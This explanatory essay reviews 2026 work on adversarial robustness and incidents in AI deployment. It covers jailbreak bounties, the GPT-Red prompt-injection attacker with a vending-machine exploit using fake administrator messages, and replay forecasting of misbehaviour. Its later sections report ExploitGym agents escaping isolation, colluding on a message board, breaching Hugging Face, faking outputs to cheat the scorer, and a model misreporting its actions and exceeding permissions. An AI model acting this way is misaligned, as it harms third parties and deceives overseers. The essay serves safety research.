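The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination worked better than either alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks Anthropic had never used to train a classifier.

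### What the Anthropic bounties found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version of the system and counted the high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak was high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Filter | Computing cost, with the original pair as 100 | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
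|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system costs 3.5% as much to run as the original filters, so it adds much less to the cost of running Claude. It would have refused about one in 2,000 queries during a month of real traffic. That count includes any harmful queries, so the share of harmless queries refused cannot be higher.

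The gain in robustness is harder to establish. The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but that rate is based on one discovery. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the original pair, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would still be about 12%. If it were as vulnerable as the previous version, that chance would be nearly 50%. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests, and the participants' attempts were not independent.

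People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

However, nobody found a universal jailbreak in the previous version's bounty either, in nearly three times as many attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme then found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had therefore missed failures that a stronger adversary could find. Cunningham and colleagues report only the bounty result for the final version, which leaves open whether the same experts could break it.

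### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI trained the model itself to resist attacks. Its approach builds on an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's system instructions come first, followed by the application developer's, then the user's, and finally text returned by tools, such as web pages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B be the responses that higher-ranking instructions allow and C the responses that satisfy the next instruction. The model should choose from

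B ∩ C if any response is in both sets, and from B otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can still follow a user's instruction to reply in French. But it should ignore a user's instruction to reveal the PIN, because no response can satisfy both that and the system message.

Guo and colleagues made training tasks simple enough for a small program to check whether the model had followed the higher-ranking instruction. This avoids the errors of a judge model but limits the subjects the tasks can cover, since no simple program can decide whether an answer about weapons is dangerous.

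During training, an attacker model repeatedly attacked the latest version of the defender and revised its attack based on the result, until it stopped or ran out of attempts. The attacker's parameters never changed, but its attacks became harder over time because it refined them against a defender that kept improving.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and measured how often it followed the higher-ranking instruction. The average over 16 tests, some covering tasks unlike those in training, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks as they went. The share of tasks on which people succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. Having a second copy of the model check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%.

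Some training tasks looked forbidden but were harmless, such as those involving a password that was not secret. The model's average score on tests of over-refusal was 95.0% with these tasks and 83.1% without them. Even with these tasks, training slightly reduced how often GPT-5 Mini's chat answers were preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

Finally, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the finished defender. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. The defender had learned to resist an attacker that could search but not learn, and it still had weaknesses that a learning attacker could exploit. Guo and colleagues suggested training the attacker and defender together, which OpenAI did on a much larger scale with GPT-Red.

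### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on a browser agent. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI uses only internally. They trained it mostly to find prompt injections, including indirect ones and direct ones, which come in a user's own message.

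For indirect attacks, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of unprotected files. If an agent searches the web, for example, GPT-Red might replace one search result, but it cannot change how the search tool works or edit the user's instruction file. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text it may alter. Attack goals include stealing simulated private data, getting the agent to run untrusted code, and deleting files.

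GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times. It writes an attack to a file and passes the file to a tool, which inserts the attack into the task and runs the defender. The tool can return the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the tokens the defender produced. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write programs that test many variations at once. In one case, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

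GPT-Red has access to token probabilities, a judge's feedback and a full record of what the agent did. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but many real attackers would have none of this information. It makes GPT-Red a better adversary for training, and probably makes its success rates higher than an ordinary attacker's.

### The seven steps of the loop

GPT-Red and the defenders start as models that already reason well. Each round of self-play then has seven steps:

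1. The system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and chooses a defender model.
2. It picks a place where the attacker can insert text, gives GPT-Red a goal, and supplies what the attacker may know about the task.
3. GPT-Red develops an attack by querying the defender, then submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
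5. The system inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues the task from there.
6. The system calculates separate rewards for the attacker and the defender.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues tested this loop on tasks from *IH-Challenge* with a smaller defender. The success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new kind of attack and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old tactics as it learned new ones.

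The developers also compared three ways to train a defender. One used an attacker that did not learn, another gave this attacker the query tool, and the third trained the attacker through self-play. Self-play produced the most robust defender on attacks held back from training. This result is the clearest evidence that a learning adversary helped, because it comes from comparing attackers directly rather than successive products.

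### Rewards and validity checks

In an indirect prompt injection task, GPT-Red earns its reward if its attack follows the rules and gets the defender to take the intended action. The defender has to ignore the attack and also finish the user's task, so it gains nothing by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. If it resists the attack but fails at the task, neither side fully succeeds, so the rewards are usually not exact opposites.

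Jailbreak tasks need a graded reward. A judge model scores the defender's answer by comparing it with a maximally harmful one, and the attacker is rewarded for a higher score and the defender for a lower one. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation, as well as attacks that already contain the harmful information and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation.

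Other checks enforce the limits on what the attacker can change. For example, a program may require an altered tool response to keep its usual format, or may limit its length. Without such checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by doing things that no real attacker could do.

The checks do not remove every false success. In one of the paper's examples, a rule forbids symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program wrongly counts as a violation. In another, the attacker asks for a data structure with at least 50 nested levels to make the defender lose count and leave out a bracket. The defender may then break its formatting rule by mistake rather than by obeying the wrong person. Training on such cases could still be useful, but they make the success rate harder to interpret.

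### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics, as attackers had in smaller self-play studies. Wallace and colleagues found that training the attacker against many defenders helped, especially when each resisted different attacks. A single tactic no longer worked against all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for weaknesses.

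They checked this by training an attacker against nine fixed models and trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual models. In public competitions, attacks have transferred more often, and those that succeeded against the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Attackers that look for each model's particular weaknesses may therefore find failures that a shared collection of attacks would miss.

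OpenAI started the final GPT-Red from GPT-5.5's parameters and trained it against a range of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published training run devoted to safety.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

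Wallace and colleagues adapted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities, because writing thousands of realistic attack scenarios by hand would be slow. When an agent working on one of these tasks reads something from outside, the system interrupts it and lets GPT-Red alter part of that material.

The method works for web searches, email, calendars, programming and third-party tools. For agents that read images, GPT-Red can create an image such as a false advertisement on a web page or an altered receipt. If it replaces an image that the agent needs, the new one must keep the facts required for the user's task. Otherwise, the defender would fail because it lacked those facts.

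As OpenAI adds new kinds of work to its models' training, it can also turn them into attack environments. This addresses one weakness of fixed attack collections, which can quickly fall behind what agents do. But the developers still choose where the attacker can make changes, what its goals are and what limits apply. If GPT-Red could alter only one tool response, for example, its search would miss failures that require changes in two places at once.

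### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. In their paper, they present the same comparison as an average attack success rate, so it is unclear how they counted repeated attempts. They also caution that people might find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

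In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained attacker based on GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a programming agent in ten new tasks. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation that closely matched the real system, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false information suggesting the message came from a trusted administrator.

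### Training and testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors to generate training attacks for its production models from GPT-5.2 on, according to the paper (the announcement says GPT-5.3). It used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. The most important results are these, with robustness meaning the share of attacks that the model resisted:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
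| Recreated competition scenarios | Below 4% of attacks succeeded | GPT-Red could query the model, which had no outside safeguards |
| Attacks, datasets and a field of work held back from training | Robustness from above 50% to 89%, depending on the set | GPT-5.6 had trained on none of these attacks |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Robustness of 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Fixed attacks from an attacker that specialised in this method |
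| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded | Attacks by the model that helped to train GPT-5.6 |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | No genuine successes | Old attacks, not adapted to GPT-5.6 |

The second row gives the range of final scores across sets, not an improvement from 50% to 89%. On the hardest set, nearly half of the attacks may have succeeded. Wallace and colleagues point out that errors in labels and rewards prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so the true failure rate may be lower.

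GPT-5.6 shows a very large improvement over GPT-5.1 against text that imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, in which the defender treats outside text as something it has already worked out. GPT-5.1, which had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from strong automatic attackers, nearly always failed. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

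An attack success rate below 4% in the competition scenarios is also a large improvement over earlier models. But this rate is an average over attempts, so it does not show how often an attacker who kept trying would succeed.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline and that the model did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues say they tested for over-refusal but, unlike Guo and colleagues, give no figures.

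### Weaker attacks for training, stronger ones for testing

For one test, Wallace and colleagues split GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one worked against a defender over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. Good performance would show that resistance to weaker attacks carried over to stronger ones. A random split would have made the test easier by giving both halves the same mix of weaker and stronger attacks.

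Near-copies of an attack could still end up on both sides of this split, because GPT-Red may produce several versions of one idea, some more successful than others. The split could also concentrate faulty items in the test, because an attack that exploits a mistake in the checking program will seem to succeed reliably.

Two other tests are further from the training data, because OpenAI held back one dataset from each broad field, such as web search, and all of the complex programming tasks. Good results on them would be better evidence that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist outside instructions in general. But many of these tests use GPT-Red's methods, so GPT-5.6 might do well by recognising GPT-Red's style in a new setting.

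### The same attacker in training and testing

GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 is low partly because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The competition test is adaptive in one sense, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but a harder test would train the attacker further against the finished model. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker this way against GPT-5 Mini, it steadily improved. Similarly, a newly trained adversary beat KataGo after nine rounds of defence. Wallace and colleagues do not report such a test on GPT-5.6.

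The replayed human attacks come from a different source, but they are old, and Gemini 2.5 also resisted old attacks far better than new ones. GPT-5.6's perfect score on old attacks therefore cannot establish that it is far more robust than Gemini 2.5 was, although it may be.

Even the lowest failure rate, 0.05%, is high if a single failure could be catastrophic. At that rate, an agent that met 10,000 attacks like these would follow about five of them. The rate in ordinary use should be lower because most material contains no attack. The figure also does not show how often GPT-5.6 would do something disastrous, because many of the direct prompt injections only make the model break a formatting rule or reveal an invented PIN.

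Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red also trained much less on images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks than on other attacks. FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol for jailbreaks, with mixed results, so their tests neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's figures for prompt injection.

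## Incidents and records from systems in operation

The record of a system in operation can contain failures that all earlier testing missed, because people give the system tasks and put it in situations that no tester thought of. Getting a failure rate from such a record is harder than from tests, because it takes reliable counts of both failures and uses, and outsiders usually have neither.

Suppose a developer reports 20 failures one year and 10 the next, with the same amount of use. If monitoring caught half of all failures in both years, the true number fell from 40 to 20. If it caught half in the first year but only a tenth in the second, the true number rose from 40 to 100. When monitoring improves, reports can increase even as the system becomes safer.

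Calculating failure rates from the counts published in 2026 would require the number of tasks the agents ran. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

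### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer with access to past traffic can estimate some failure rates before releasing a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
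2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks through the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grader models count the known kinds, and the share of answers showing each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the rate in real traffic.

In symbols, let D_Y be the distribution of conversations with the existing model, Y, and let F(X, h) be the probability that the new model, X, misbehaves in its next answer to conversation h. The forecast is

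the average of F(X, h) over conversations h drawn from D_Y

The true rate is the same average over D_X, the conversations people later have with the new model. The forecast can therefore be wrong because the conversations change, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in the real product.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They improved the method after the model's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows rates per 100,000 answers for six of the 20 kinds.

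| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the worst error among the 20 forecasts.

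Over three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Fabricated facts were about 70 times as common as extremism, so a method that only ranked common failures above rare ones would also have a high correlation. A fairer baseline is to assume that rates will not change from the previous model. The replay was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. Rates changed at least 1.5-fold for 11 kinds, and the replay was closer for eight of these, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much.

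The replay predicted changes much better than OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the usual test. A fixed set of difficult prompts can expose weaknesses, but it was a poor guide to whether failures were becoming more common in ordinary use.

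To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period when it was in use, then compared the resulting rates with those observed in that period. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

### Whether models recognise a replay

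Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each ordinary evaluation. They also looked for reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading the model, and found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of transcripts from the other evaluations.

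GPT-5.2 labelled replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often, so evaluation awareness should distort replay results much less than ordinary test results. A more capable model might still notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and services outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate tool responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time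 without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

### Rare failures and outside evaluators

The replay method is still far from able to measure catastrophic failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that this rules out any new kind occurring more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 answers, if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. A failure just below that limit would still happen almost 290 times in ten million answers.

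Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but this would still miss a failure that depends on an ability or tool the old model lacked, because the new model would have no occasion to use it in the old conversations.

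Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's private traffic, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with the private traffic to 2.44-fold with WildChat. The public conversations still roughly showed which failures were common, and anyone could use them to compare models from different companies.

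Anthropic's test of its filter on real traffic measured only how often it would refuse, not how often harmful answers would get past it.

### Failures found during internal use

Developers can also let their own staff use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it.

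OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. This procedure closely resembles adversarial training, except that the failures came from ordinary work rather than from an adversary. The replay also has the same weakness as a test on old attacks, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing these sessions.

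### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious documented case of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks models to exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 13, they had obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

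METR and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had never intended to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

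OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. In Greenblatt's somewhat different account, they found a way to produce the answers within hours but expected the scoring program to reject them for cheating. The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while mapping out what it could do.

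The agents overstepped their task without instructions from any outside attacker, but many joined only after reading other agents' messages. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

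### Whether adversarial training could have covered the breach

The reports do not say whether adversarial training could have prevented the breach, but they offer some evidence. OpenAI's training against prompt injection had worked very well in the company's own tests of GPT-5.6, but it teaches a model to resist an attacker. The first agents to overstep were trying to finish their task and had no attacker's instructions to ignore, so the training would probably have done little to stop them. It might have made later agents more wary of messages on the board.

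GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a small share of the activity, which could mean that the model behaved better or only that fewer agents were running on it.

OpenAI now plans to train and test its models for adversarial robustness to messages from unverified sources, including other agents, which might slow the spread of such behaviour. Training to prevent the first agent from overstepping would need an adversary that chooses the whole situation, not just one that inserts text. The adversary could, for example, set an impossible task and leave a forbidden shortcut available. Christiano's original proposal, in which the adversary acts as the environment, allows for this.

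Such training would also need a grader that could detect when an agent had overstepped. OpenAI's training had often rewarded overstepping instead. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the main model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased during one of those runs. Adversarial training would therefore have had to remove behaviour that ordinary training was strengthening.

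### The warnings before the breach

The agents' behaviour had been visible for two months. According to OpenAI's report:

- On May 8, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through an internal service.
- On May 12, another left a message there asking for a missing file, and a message board grew from such notes.
- By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.
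- On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it need not stop.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.
- On July 8, agents started a new message board and reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time why the message board was significant.

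OpenAI's training runs had already produced the behaviour, and its staff had seen some of it, but nobody treated those observations as a reason to stop. A stronger adversary would have produced more examples, but OpenAI was not acting on the ones it had. This problem is therefore different from a failure that no adversary can find.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of a released product. Both claims deserve caution, because OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying the incident and calls the second result preliminary. If agents attacked outside systems in half of all runs without those protections,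 a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in one run in 200.

METR and Redwood could not check these claims either. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, and almost all of their data came from July 7 to 13. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Another difficulty with operating records is that the system under investigation may try to change them. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made a command appear to produce a false result. These were obvious trials, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original records. The deception seldom seemed aimed at people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A more careful attempt could have been much harder to detect.

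The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse in that it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

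In this case, too, the model overstepped without an outside attacker. Training against prompt injection would not directly address either fault, because a model can mislead its user or exceed its permission even when every instruction it receives is legitimate. Adversarial training could in principle address both if the adversary searched for tasks that make these faults more likely and the grader could see what the model actually did.

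OpenAI acted on the warning from these tests. The warning is good evidence that the tests could detect a decline from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence that they could detect rare failures. A model could score better than its predecessor on both measures and still cause a catastrophe once in a million tasks.

OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This is closer to discarding a bad candidate than to training it until it passes the tests, the practice Christiano warned against. But if OpenAI made many new versions and chose the first to pass the same tests, it could release a model with faults those tests miss. Using new tests for later versions would reduce this risk.

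### Evidence before training continues

Developers have usually assessed safety before releasing a model, but the breach involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so such a review would have come too late. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and early evidence of Astra's cybersecurity ability as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

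In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

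According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, the model's own behaviour and the product's built-in controls matter more.

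An argument of this kind depends heavily on whether the layers of protection fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions independently, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. But if one dangerous action in a thousand exploits a weakness they share, at least one in a thousand gets through. OpenAI's technical report calls for overlapping, independent safeguards, but a safety case would have to show that they are independent.

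OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Singh reports that training resumed on October 1 with no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment. Teams of these models try to reach the internet, break out of their isolation and contact agents they are supposed to be separated from.

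This applies an adversarial search to the container instead of the model inside it, and a search that finds nothing is as hard to interpret as one run on the model. In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Another drawback of using the strongest available models is that a misaligned one could deliberately fail to report an escape route. Hubinger saw the same difficulty in building an overseer from the model it oversees.

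METR has also asked companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. It would prefer independent researchers to do this work, or at least to review it. If the logs also recorded how many tasks the agents had run and how closely they were monitored, outsiders could begin to estimate failure rates instead of only counting reports.
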